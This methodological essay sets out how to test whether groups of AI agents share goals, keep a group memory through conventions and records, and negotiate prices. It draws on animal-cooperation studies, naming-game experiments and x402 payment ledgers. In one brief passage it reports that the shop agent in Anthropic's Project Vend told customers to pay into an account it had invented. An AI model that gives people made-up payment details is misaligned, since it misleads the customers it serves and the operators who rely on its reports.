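Small AI groups could still match or beat people when the feedback was only "too high" or "too low". Two DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering needed fewer than 7 rounds on average, compared with 9.3 for people. Success at a joint task is therefore a poor guide to how a group coordinates. Maini and colleagues also trained a model to change its guess less often, so even a player that keeps the same guess may do so only because of its training.

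All five models Riedl tested date from 2025 or earlier. No one seems to have published a rerun of his synergy tests on 2026 models, and Riedl and Rosas still rely on the original experiments. How far the results apply to current agents is unknown.

### Does the prompt build in the result?

The think-about-others prompt asks each agent to consider what roles the others may be playing and to adapt its own guess "to complement the group". Agents that then complement one another may only be following instructions. Every prompt in the experiment, including the plain one, also tells the agent to help its group reach the number.

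The objection is compatible with Riedl's claim that prompts can steer a group towards this kind of coordination. It also leaves open whether the agents shared a goal, because a person may set the goal as long as the agents work out the method. The agents had to work out how to complement partners they could not see, and the same instruction did not help the smallest Llama model. But the experiment cannot show that agents would start to complement one another without being asked. It also cannot distinguish thinking about the others from obeying the instruction to fit in with them.

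Further controls could separate these possibilities. One would ask agents to predict the others' guesses, without mentioning roles or complementing. Another would ask them to reason at equal length about something irrelevant. A third would keep the original prompt but pair agents with recorded partners, whose guesses are fixed in advance. If these agents scored as high on I₃ as agents with live partners, the score would not depend on mutual adjustment.

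The agents' writing about one another does little to show whether they share a goal. One of Riedl's agents explained that if somebody else picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely". This would make sense if each guess were compared with the target separately, but the game adds the guesses together. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) similarly concludes that agents collaborating in a physical or simulated space may coordinate better, or mention a partner often, without reasoning about what that partner thinks.

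Agents sometimes coordinate without being asked to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could read entries that other agents had left in a shared store. When a list had shown an agent such an entry, the agent went on to read one in 213 of 215 runs, and in 280 of 286 runs of a second implementation. The paper does not establish how much of this depends on the prompt's wording. Reading another agent's entry is also compatible with a society, an economy or a shared objective, because an agent working only on its own task would read whatever might help.

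### Disturbing the partnership

Researchers who study animals and small children cannot ask their subjects what they intend, so they try to infer intentions by changing what a subject's partner does. In the *loose-string task*, a rope runs through loops on a platform that holds food. Two animals can pull the platform in if each takes one end, but if only one animal pulls, the rope slips out of the loops.

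Solving a cooperative task is weak evidence of a shared goal, as the title of *Pigs solve a cooperative task without showing a clear understanding* indicates. Two animals that both pull whenever they see a rope will sometimes pull at the same time. *Ape duos and trios* therefore treats a delay as the critical test. One animal reaches the rope first, and it should wait if it understands that the task requires a partner. According to *Keas Perform Similarly to Chimpanzees and Elephants when Solving Collaborative Tasks*, dogs have waited 2 seconds but not 15, chimpanzees 30 seconds and elephants 45. *Wolves and dogs recruit human partners in the cooperative string-pulling task* lists ravens, grey parrots and rooks among the species that did not wait, although a later study contradicts this for ravens.

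Even an animal that waits for its partner may only have learned to pull when another animal is beside it. *Dogs take into account the actions of a human partner* distinguishes attention to a partner's presence from attention to its actions. A tester can separate the two by using a partner that is present but idle.

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, gave 32 children, aged 18 or 24 months, four tasks that needed two people. In one, a player had to hold up a cylinder while the other took a toy out of it. At set moments, the adult partner stopped for 15 seconds and only looked at the child. Every child tried at least once to get him to rejoin, for example by pointing at the cylinder or pushing a handle towards him, and on average the children communicated with him in about 60% of the interruptions. Three human-reared chimpanzees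 went through 22 interruptions with a familiar caretaker and never tried to get her to rejoin. They mostly tried to get the food alone or lost interest.

Three chimpanzees are too few to support a conclusion about the species, and the researchers could not reliably code where the animals looked. Warneken and colleagues also admit they cannot fully exclude another explanation for the children's behaviour. A child may treat the adult as a "social tool" that has stopped working, and point at the cylinder much as one presses a button again. Their best evidence against this is that 30 of the 32 children tried at least once to put the toy back after getting it out, as if they wanted to go on playing together.

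The table adapts these ideas to AI agents. It shows what we would expect in each of the three situations from the agent that remains or has the choice.

| Change | Same goal, pursued separately | Goals that happen to fit | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the partner | Carries on as before | Carries on until it lacks something the partner supplied, then looks for another source | Asks what happened, tries to bring the partner back or covers its part |
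| Delay the partner | Starts at once | Waits only if its own task needs the partner's output | Waits or prepares the ground, and adjusts when the partner arrives |
| Make the partner fail | Takes no notice | Helps if the failure holds up its own task | Helps even if its own part is unaffected |
| Swap the roles | Does the new job as well as its skills allow | Has no reason to take on the other's job unless it serves its own goal | Takes over quickly because it has followed the partner's work |
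| Offer a better solo reward | Takes it | Takes it if it is worth more than what the partner supplies | Often declines, or gives notice and hands over its work |

The expectations are tendencies, and several need an adjustment because language models differ from toddlers and chimpanzees.

*Removal* is subject to the social-tool problem, because an agent that messages a silent partner five times may do the same when a web service stops responding. The tester can run the test once with a partner agent and once with an automated service that supplies the same output. If the agent only repeats its request in both cases, it is treating the partner as a tool. If it also tells the partner what has changed and offers to take over some of the work, a shared goal becomes more likely.

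The *delay* test is informative only if waiting has a downside for the agent. An animal at the rope has to wait with food in front of it, but no time passes for a language model between one step and the next. The tester should therefore limit the agent's steps and make each check on the partner use one up. The prompt also must not say that both agents have to act at the same time, because then waiting would show only that the agent can follow instructions.

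*Failure* needs the comparison with strangers described earlier, because an agent may help anyone in difficulty, as small children often do. The Max Planck Society's *Baby's helping hands* (2006) describes another study by Warneken and Tomasello, in which 18-month-old children helped adults they had never met, such as one who had dropped something out of reach.

A *role swap* is uninformative if both agents run on the same model, since each already has the skills for both jobs. To make it informative, the tester can add a detail to the partner's job that an agent could learn only by following the partner's work. For example, one supplier's files might list the day before the month. An agent that had followed only its own part would get those dates wrong after the swap.

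The *solo reward* test offers an agent a reward it can get by leaving its partner, to help tell whether it is working with the partner or merely using it. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) learn to act with other individuals* cites a study in which chimpanzees recruited a partner when they needed one and picked the more effective of two. An animal that only wanted its own food could do the same. *Pet dogs prefer to work alone than to engage in a challenging cooperative task with conspecifics* describes a similar choice and gives the result in its title. For an AI agent, a reward matters only if its instructions make it matter. If the prompt says to maximise its own points, leaving the partner shows obedience, and so does staying if the prompt says to be loyal. The prompt should therefore state the joint task and the value of the solo offer without ranking them. Even then, an agent with a shared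 goal may reasonably leave for a large enough reward, so whether it warns its partner first is better evidence than whether it leaves.

These tests work best together. An agent could pass the removal or failure test because it is generally helpful, or the delay test because it is cautious. Either trait alone would be less likely to produce every result in the table's last column, especially if the agent treats strangers differently.

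### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to use a single agent's behaviour to measure how strongly it pursues a goal. One common method compares the agent's actions with those of an ideal agent that has the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a more general version, which scores how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal with some degree of reliability than by guessing at random. If an agent repeatedly chooses between two options and picks the one that serves the goal 90% of the time, it scores about 0.53 bits per choice. An agent that picks at random scores 0.

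The goals "finish my part" and "get the whole job done" predict identical choices as long as an agent serves the group by doing its own part, so observing more of those choices can't show which goal it has. The tester has to create situations in which the two goals conflict, for example by letting the agent finish its own part only with computing time that its partner needs more. For the same reason, it matters whether agents risk their own task for others, as some reportedly did on the OpenAI message board. If an agent chose the whole job in 18 of 20 hypothetical conflicts, the joint goal would predict 18 of its choices correctly and "finish my part" would predict two.

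*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) states a more general objection in its title. A tester can always invent a goal that fits a record after the fact, even if it is only the goal of doing exactly what the agent did. Testers can limit this by naming the candidate goals before the experiment and checking how well each one predicts behavior in new situations. But someone still has to choose the candidates, and anyone who thinks goals exist only in an observer's description will not accept better predictions as proof that a goal exists in the agents themselves.

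An agent that doesn't help a stuck partner may be indifferent to the joint outcome or unable to help. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for ability by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it has been given. To test for a shared goal, the tester can first give the agent its partner's problem as a task of its own. Suppose the agent solves the problem 90% of the time as its own task but attempts it in only 10% of the runs in which its partner is stuck. Then inability doesn't explain the lack of help, though the agent may not have noticed that its partner was stuck, which the tester should be able to check in the log. If the agent solves the problem only 10% of the time even as its own task, its failure to help is very little evidence of indifference.

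*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) checks for habits by changing the layout of an agent's grid world without changing the task's difficulty, then testing whether the agent behaves just as well. A tester could do the same to a team by renaming the files, reordering the list of jobs and changing which agent meets the obstacle. A team that copes only with the original arrangement has probably learned a routine. The study also examines the model's internal activity, and a similar probe could look for signs that an agent keeps track of its partner's progress. These would show that the agent has the information it needs to adjust, but not that the two share a goal, because a competitor would keep track of the same thing.

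## Testing for persistent memory

Of the three claims, only the claim that agents form a society requires shared memory. AI agents can keep something of the past in five places:

| Where the past is kept | Whose behaviour it can change | How a tester removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The context window | One agent's, until the session ends or the software compresses the text | Start a new session |
| An agent's own notes | One agent's, whenever it loads them | Delete or replace the files |
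| A record that others can read, such as a wiki | That of any agent that opens it | Delete or replace the record |
| A convention carried in behaviour | That of any agent that deals with those who follow it | Replace the members who follow it |
| The model's weights, the internal numbers set in training | That of every agent running on the model | Switch to another model |

Only a shared record or a convention can give a group a memory of its own. The model's weights also retain information from the past, but every copy of the model has that information, including copies that never joined the group.

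Private notes, even if they all agree, give a group persistent memory only if they change something that others can observe. Suppose ten agents each lose money to the same dishonest seller and each writes a warning in its own file. An eleventh agent that joins the next day cannot read the files, so it loses money too. But if the ten refuse to deal with the seller and the newcomer copies them, the group has a convention, which may survive after the ten have left.

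### The platform's archive

A platform can store every post its agents write without the agents remembering any of them. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected the OpenClaw set-up of one representative Moltbook agent. Posts that the agent reads on a visit enter its context, which the software later discards. The agent's daily notes and long-term memory file include those posts only if the agent decides to write them down.

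Dube and colleagues also estimate that a typical post makes up less than 0.8% of the text the model reads, and that instructions, tool descriptions and the agent's own files make up nearly all the rest. This share is a poor measure of influence, since a one-line question after a long document can still determine the answer. Their conclusion that agents lack persistent social memory is also slightly too strong, because an agent can choose to save what it reads. But their account does show why an archive of posts isn't enough to establish that the group has a memory, since an old post belongs to that memory only if agents still find it and act on it.

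### Asking agents what they remember

The simplest test is to ask agents about their community. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes 45 posts that the researchers published on Moltbook in the voice of a newcomer. Fifteen asked for must-read posts, fifteen for accounts to follow and fifteen for a general introduction to the community. The researchers posted each request in five communities, using three wordings in each.

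Thirty of the posts received no comments. Of the 15 that did, only five drew comments that named an account or a post. The references were valid under only one of those five, and even there the recommendations did not agree. The references under the other four were invalid or inconsistent, and the researchers describe them as hallucinated.

Five posts are too few for a precise estimate. Assuming they are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share with valid references runs from under 1% to about 72%. The 30 posts without comments are hard to interpret, because the agents may not have known the answer or may never have seen the question. In the study's data, 81% of posts had comments, so the newcomer posts attracted unusually little attention.

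A tester could improve the probe by asking about a real account and a fictitious one. Agents that describe both with equal confidence are inventing their memories. The tester could also ask the same models the questions without giving them access to Moltbook, to see how often they invent names anyway. Even the improved probe would mainly measure how well known an account is. People shake hands without knowing who started the custom, and agents could likewise keep a practice whose founder none of them can name.

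The study also looked at whether the same agents stayed influential. The researchers calculated PageRank from each day's network of comments, a score that is high for agents who receive attention from other high-scoring agents. They ranked the agents by score, found the largest gap between consecutive scores and called every agent above it a supernode. The number of supernodes stayed in single digits, and their identities changed from day to day.

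This method can exaggerate turnover. If the largest gap comes after the sixth account on Monday and after the first on Tuesday, an account that stays in third place drops off the list without losing any influence. However, other evidence suggests that attention was thinly spread. The most commented-on agent, Eudaemon_0, received 4,462 of about 1.8 million comments, or 0.24%. This counts against lasting leaders on Moltbook, but a society can keep its institutions while its leaders change, as when a parliament continues after an election.

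### Wiping the store

In a wipe test, the tester lets several groups of agents work until they have an established practice, then deletes the record for a random half of the groups and checks whether their behaviour changes.

*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) shows that losing a record can have a large effect. Its agents arranged meetings by message. With the entire history available, they repeated an already rejected request about 11% of the time. That rate rose to 80% under one rule that limited how much history they kept, and to 58% under another. These were records of the agents' own conversations, so the result shows that the agents used their history, not that the group had a shared memory.

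Swapping records between groups is a better test than deleting them, because an emptier context can change behaviour by itself. For example, one group might number its drafts while another labels them by date. If the first group switches to dates after receiving the second group's record, the record carries the practice. The tester also has to start new sessions and deal with copies in private notes, because an agent could otherwise restore the removed record within minutes.

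If nothing changes after a wipe, the practice may persist through the members' conduct, the prompt or the weights. The agents may also never have used the record. *Memorix* (2026) examined systems that store shared memory and retrieve part of it for each task. The best system included only 79% of the shared memory in the first recall of every related task, and two others included 58% and 63%. A file's name can also affect whether an agent uses it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ignores instruction files called AGENTS.md, and most runs of three of the paper's tests failed when the file had that name.

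An agent may also retrieve a record without acting on it. The shared-store experiments in which agents opened one another's entries without being asked showed only that the agents read them. To check whether agents use what they read, a tester can plant a harmless, distinctive detail in a record, such as a new folder for finished work, and see whether the agents put their files there.

Some of what looks like a group's memory comes from the system's design. *Agentsensus* (2026) found that agents in simulated stories shared far more memories with those they had talked to than with others, but it acknowledges that its rule for merging memories is designed to produce this overlap. The agents saved and recalled memories constantly but never chose to link, revise or forget one. A designed store can still serve a society, as a public library does, but the overlap it creates is not evidence that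 the agents built a common memory themselves.

### Replacing the members

A replacement test checks whether a practice continues after all its founders have been replaced. The tester removes one member at a time and adds a newcomer with the same model and prompt but no notes, until no founder is left. To find out whether newcomers can learn the practice from other members' conduct alone, the tester also hides any written record from them.

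Here is a made-up example. Ten groups of eight agents each label their finished jobs with either Q or M, and the founders of each group have settled on one letter. After every founder has gone, nine of the ten groups still use their founders' letter. If a group without a memory were equally likely to end up with either letter, the chance of nine or more matches would be

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1.1%.

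The calculation treats the ten groups as ten observations, although they contain 80 agents, because agents with a common history are not independent. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after 30 rounds of interaction, the answers that copies of one model gave to personality questions had drifted, even though the questions were unrelated to what the copies had discussed.

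The 1.1% also assumes that the model has no preference between the letters. Suppose that the founders of all ten groups had chosen M, and that new groups of this model settle on M 90% of the time anyway. Then the chance of nine or more matches without any memory is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 74%.

The tester therefore has to measure the preference first. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that asking single agents to pick a letter is not enough.

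### The naming game

Ashery and colleagues usually used groups of 24 agents. At each step, a program paired two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions but not the fact that it belonged to a larger group. With ten names to choose from, groups running on three of the four models agreed on one name within 15 rounds of the whole population. Groups running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

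When the researchers offered only Q and M, single Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, showing no detectable preference. Yet all 40 groups of such agents settled on M. The preference appears only once agents have a history to respond to. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Over many interactions, asymmetries like this one led every group to settle on M.

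In the made-up example, every group might have arrived at M again without the founders' influence, and a tester who checked only single agents would have missed this. To detect it, the tester can run control groups that never had founders, and give the founders of five groups Q and those of the other five M. Newcomers who merely follow the model's preference will then match their founders in about five groups on average. The chance of nine or more matches is at most 1.1%, however strong the preference is.

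The test is harder to pass when groups start on the less favoured letter. When Ashery and colleagues gave every Llama 3.1 agent a memory containing only Q, the group switched to M at once. With the other three models, both letters remained stable. The researchers did not replace any members, but each agent remembered only a few interactions, so those conventions lasted longer than any agent's memory of how they began.

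They also measured how many *committed* agents, which always play the other letter, it takes to overturn a convention. Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, five of 24 were enough in either direction. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent could overturn a convention on the weaker letter, but overturning the stronger letter took six. For Llama 2, overturning the stronger letter took 16 of 24 agents, a majority. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. How firmly a group keeps a convention therefore depends heavily on the model and the letter, as well as on the group's past.

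Critics objected that the models may know the naming game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that groups favoured some names even when individual agents had no initial preference. Knowing the game could explain why agents try to match, but they would not know from that alone which of two arbitrary letters to choose.

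Newer models may reach agreement without any shared history. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six models reached a convention at the earliest point the researchers' rule could detect. Full records survive for five of them, and in those the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions. The agents evidently saw the names in the same order and took the top one, much as Schelling's subjects picked Grand Central Station. Ashery and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the list for every agent at every interaction. In one run of the newer study, six committed agents out of 24 overturned an established convention within 162 interactions.

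### Passing a practice to a new generation

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a replacement test. In the experiment, pairs of agents treated a fictional alien. One agent could see its symptoms, and the other knew the remedies. Every character they sent used up time, and between rounds they could discuss how to improve. Under a tight limit, pairs running on strong models invented codes. In one code, "T1 lf gnt 12s" stood for a whole sentence about a gentle tone lasting 12 seconds.

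After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the agent that saw the symptoms. The newcomer could read the messages and actions of the last 0, 1, 5 or 10 rounds, but not the discussions in which the original pair had defined its code. The new pair then played 11 rounds, and the researchers compared its success rate with the original pair's when it kept playing. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, but they learned some codes much more easily than others. With one GPT 5.4 code, the original pair succeeded 85% of the time and the new pair 97%. With one Opus 4.7 code, the rates were 94% for the original pair and 55% for the new one.

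Llama 3.3 agents never developed a code themselves, but some that joined as newcomers had moderate success using a code that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had invented. They must have learned it from the group, not from their model's own habits. However, one founder always remained, and newcomers often asked it what a symbol meant, so the test does not show whether a code would survive after both founders had left.

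A practice is also much more likely to survive one replacement than many. If it has, say, a 95% chance of surviving each replacement, it has only a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of surviving ten. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found losses of this kind when agents passed on a short account of their experience instead of the experience itself. All six models it tested lost something at a handover, and a chain of eight agents got only as far as a single agent did in about four lives.

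A written record that outlives its author doesn't guarantee progress either. *TerraLingua* (2026), which simulates a world where agents die and leave artifacts behind, assumes that a culture can build on itself only if later members also faithfully copy what they find.

What survives may reflect the learners more than the founders. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes how languages change when each generation learns from a limited number of examples, which favours whatever is easier to learn. Agents could therefore drift towards their model's default behaviour while appearing to develop a tradition. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) that had this problem. Over ten generations, the more successful half of the agents survived and advised the newcomers.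 Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, but the design could not rule out that each model's new strategies tended in one direction regardless of selection. The later study therefore added a neutral condition to measure how much the agents change without selection.

### Starting from different histories

The history test gives otherwise identical groups different pasts and checks whether they stay different. This happened naturally in Ashery and colleagues' experiments. When Llama 3 groups could choose between the names F and J, 24 of 40 groups settled on F and 16 on J. The groups had the same model and prompt, so the difference came from chance events early on. When the choice was between Q and M, all 40 groups settled on M, so nothing about a group's past can be inferred from its choice.

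For more complicated outcomes, a tester needs a measure of how far apart groups end up. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied agents that recommended songs under the influence of earlier recommendations. It ran eight separate worlds with the same 48 songs at each level of influence. It measured *unpredictability*, the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds, across all songs and all 28 pairs of worlds. A song with 10% of recommendations in one world and 4% in another contributes 6 percentage points for that pair. Worlds where agents can't see earlier choices will also differ a little by chance, so a tester should subtract the unpredictability measured in those worlds.

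Similarity between groups can be misleading too. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reran one simulated world several times from the same starting point. Some pairs of agents formed in multiple runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. Someone who saw only one run might have attributed such a pair to the agents' history together, when it was partly due to how they were set up.

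The groups also need the same connections and memory length. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game 432 times with 16 agents. Each agent was linked to three others and remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Longer memory slowed agreement in decentralised networks. In centralised ones it made the group settle sooner, but often with several competing names still in use. Two groups could therefore differ permanently because of who is linked to whom, regardless of their pasts.

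Even when a lasting difference between groups comes from their past, individual agents may be preserving it separately, if each still has notes from its first day. To check, the tester can combine the history test with replacement by randomly assigning the groups different starting practices and then replacing every member. If the groups still differ in the same way, and the newcomers could not read the founders' private notes, the newcomers must have learned the practices from a shared record or from other members' conduct.

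## Testing for negotiation over resources and for prices

An economy can manage without shared memory if the agents settle every deal on the spot, but it cannot manage without deals. Before talk of trade counts as trade, four conditions have to hold:

- *Scarcity.* The agents exchange something that is scarce to them, such as computing time or money.
- *Control.* Each agent can hand over what it offers, and can also keep it.
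- *Responsive offers.* Terms change in reply to counter-offers. A shop with fixed prices also trades, as long as its customers can walk away, but it doesn't negotiate.
- *Transfer.* The goods or the money actually change hands.

A post about a currency meets none of these conditions, however many agents write one.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market that met all four. For one week, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each agent then had $100 to spend and could not consult the employee it represented. One agent priced an old folding bike at about $75, another offered $55, and they settled on $65. In the run whose results were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over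 the goods. People designed the market and said what they wanted, but the agents chose their trading partners and agreed on the terms.

### Checking the ledger

The first test compares what agents say about their trades with a record they cannot write themselves. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which describes a small office shop that a Claude agent ran for about a month in 2025, shows why this record is needed. For a time, the agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Its messages looked like sales, but payments to that account could not have reached the shop.

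The most widely used protocol for payments by AI agents, x402, leaves a public record of payments. An agent requests a paid service, the server replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment, usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the fee. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million such payments on the blockchain Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each on average.

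The researchers then followed the money in both directions, to see who had funded the paying account and where the recipient's takings went.

| What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an account pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of accounts | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
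| Unattributed: the money reaches an account outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three accounts produced most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. In the largest internal group, one funder gave 337 accounts identical sums of $40 or $50. Those accounts made 31.6 million payments to a recipient called lnpay, which sent 98% of the $415,765 it received back to the funder. Operators have a motive to do this because public rankings list services by number of payments, and it costs them almost nothing because the facilitators cover the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate the fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $356,000.

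Genuine trade between independent parties therefore amounts to between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached a service in the protocol's main public catalogue. The upper figure includes every payment that the ledger doesn't prove fictitious. Internal payments count towards it because a company might use them to settle real business done elsewhere. The catalogue's 25,163 offers on Base lead to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 ever earned $10 or more.

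*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), in a version with data up to 1 September 2026, found even less money. It counted 432,913 payments through one x402 system on Base, totaling $130,171, most of which moved in circular transfers on a single day.

Neither study can show how much of this is trade between AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised USDC transfer. Ling and colleagues counted only payments that went through known facilitators, but this doesn't show that an AI agent decided to pay. The recipient may also be an ordinary web service with fixed prices, in which case nobody negotiated. The protocol has a scheme for variable prices, but the 11 recipients that advertised it earned about $1,041 in total, including their fixed-price sales.

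The timing of payments in the ledger hints at how many of them people initiated. Among accounts with at least 50 payments, the customers of catalogue services were mostly active at certain hours of the day. On a scale where 0 means an even rate around the clock, their median was 0.79, compared with 0.08 for the accounts that made fictitious payments. Ling and colleagues take a daily rhythm as a sign of human demand. If they are right, the payments most likely to be genuine are also the most likely to have started with a person's request, though an agent might still have chosen what to buy and from whom.

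### What random traders achieve

Even when the ledger confirms that trades took place and both sides did well, the agents may not be skilled traders. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) studied double auctions, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade happens when the two meet. They replaced people with programs that bid at random, restricted only from buying above their own value or selling below their own cost. These markets achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. They concluded that most of the efficiency came from the market's rules, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

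A small example with made-up numbers shows how this works. Three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers can supply one unit each at a cost of 3, 5 and 7. The greatest possible gain comes from trades among the first two buyers and the first two sellers:

(10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10.

A trade between the last buyer and the last seller would lose 1.

Now let chance pick who trades. At each step, a program chooses at random among the pairs in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. The two trade and leave, and this continues until no such pair remains. The market can end in only two ways. If the best two buyers have traded with the best two sellers, the others cannot trade without a loss, and the total gain is 10. Otherwise all six traders find a partner, and the gain is

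(10 + 8 + 6) − (3 + 5 + 7) = 9.

At the start, eight pairs can trade without a loss, and four of them match a good buyer with a good seller. After such a trade, three pairs remain possible, and only one leads to a total gain of 10. Random traders therefore reach the best outcome with probability 4/8 × 1/3 = 1/6, and their average gain is 9 + 1/6 ≈ 9.2, or 92% of the maximum.

With actual random bids they do slightly better, because the buyers who value the good most and the sellers with the lowest costs are more likely to agree. If buyers bid randomly between 0 and their value and sellers ask randomly between their cost and 10, the average gain is about 9.5, so achieving 9.5 in this market is not evidence of skill.

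Bad trades do unusually little harm in this market. Even traders who accepted any loss would all find partners and gain 9 in total. Changing the third buyer's value to 2 and the third seller's cost to 9 shows the effect of banning losses. The greatest possible gain is still 10, but traders who accept losses now gain only 3 in total, while random traders who refuse them average 8. A tester who wants to detect skill should choose a market in which bad trades are costly and run it many times.

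The random traders also have to follow exactly the same rules as the agents. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced the 1993 results but found that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the market's rules.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built comparisons of this kind into a larger experiment that simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an AI agent. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in the other. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

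Agents running on the stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than picking either a random business or the cheapest one among those that sold the right items. When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the optimum. They also did better than picking at random among the businesses that met every requirement, so finding a suitable business does not explain all of their success.

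When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may perform better.

### Cutting the supply

A tester can learn little about prices from high gains from trade. In the first market above, the buyer at 10 and the seller at 3 could agree on any price in between. If the market has a going price, it should lie between 6 and 7, because that is the only range where exactly two buyers want to buy and exactly two sellers want to sell. A tester can therefore check whether prices settle in that range and whether they move when something becomes scarcer.

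If the tester removes the seller with a cost of 3, the going price should rise to between 7 and 8. But the random traders' prices rise too. If each price falls at random between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, the average price of their first trade rises from 6.5 to 7.1. This happens because the cheapest seller is gone and the remaining possible trades are more expensive, even though no trader has noticed a shortage.

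Even an intervention needs a null model, such as traders who act at random. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) examined price limits that should make no difference, such as a ceiling above the going price. Such limits do affect people's trades in laboratory markets, and random traders reproduced many of the effects, but not all.

A tester can distinguish the agents from random traders by announcing the supply cut in advance. Sellers that understand the announcement should raise their asking prices or hold back stock before the cut, while random traders cannot react until it happens. The tester should also check whether prices converge, as they should when agents compare offers. Random prices stay scattered. Sellers can also reach a single price by agreement, in which case they may punish a seller that undercuts the rest.

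The shop in *Project Vend* traded for real money, but its prices hardly responded to scarcity. The agent raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a kind of citrus fruit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. The agent sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take it for free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers talked it into many discounts.

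According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the shop did better after its operators switched to newer models, let the agent see what it had paid for each item, and told it to research prices before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The operators also added a second agent as chief executive, after which discounts fell by about 80%. However, the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

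Better prices in this shop thus partly reflect the instructions that people wrote. People also had to approve the shop's purchases. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

Sometimes costs change without a tester changing them. On 1 January 2026, the largest x402 facilitator began charging a fee for each payment, and daily payments fell by about 684,000. The fee may have reduced demand, but some of the biggest operators also wound down their campaigns that month, and Ling and colleagues do not try to separate the two causes.

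### A stock that agents can use up

Agents may also draw on a shared resource, as the users of Ostrom's fisheries did. In a made-up example, five agents share a pool of 100 computing credits, and whatever they leave at the end of the day grows by 25% overnight, up to a maximum of 100. Together they can take 20 credits a day indefinitely, because the remaining 80 grow back to 100. If they take 30 a day, the pool runs short on the fifth day.

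A pool can last without negotiation. Five agents might each take 4 credits because their prompts tell them to be frugal, or because the model tends to divide things equally. The tester can create a reason to negotiate by giving one agent an urgent job that needs 8 credits and telling only that agent about it. If the agents negotiate, the one with the urgent job should ask the others to take less, and they might each take 3 that day, perhaps in return for credits later. If they don't negotiate, the others will keep taking 4, and the total will rise from 20 to 24.

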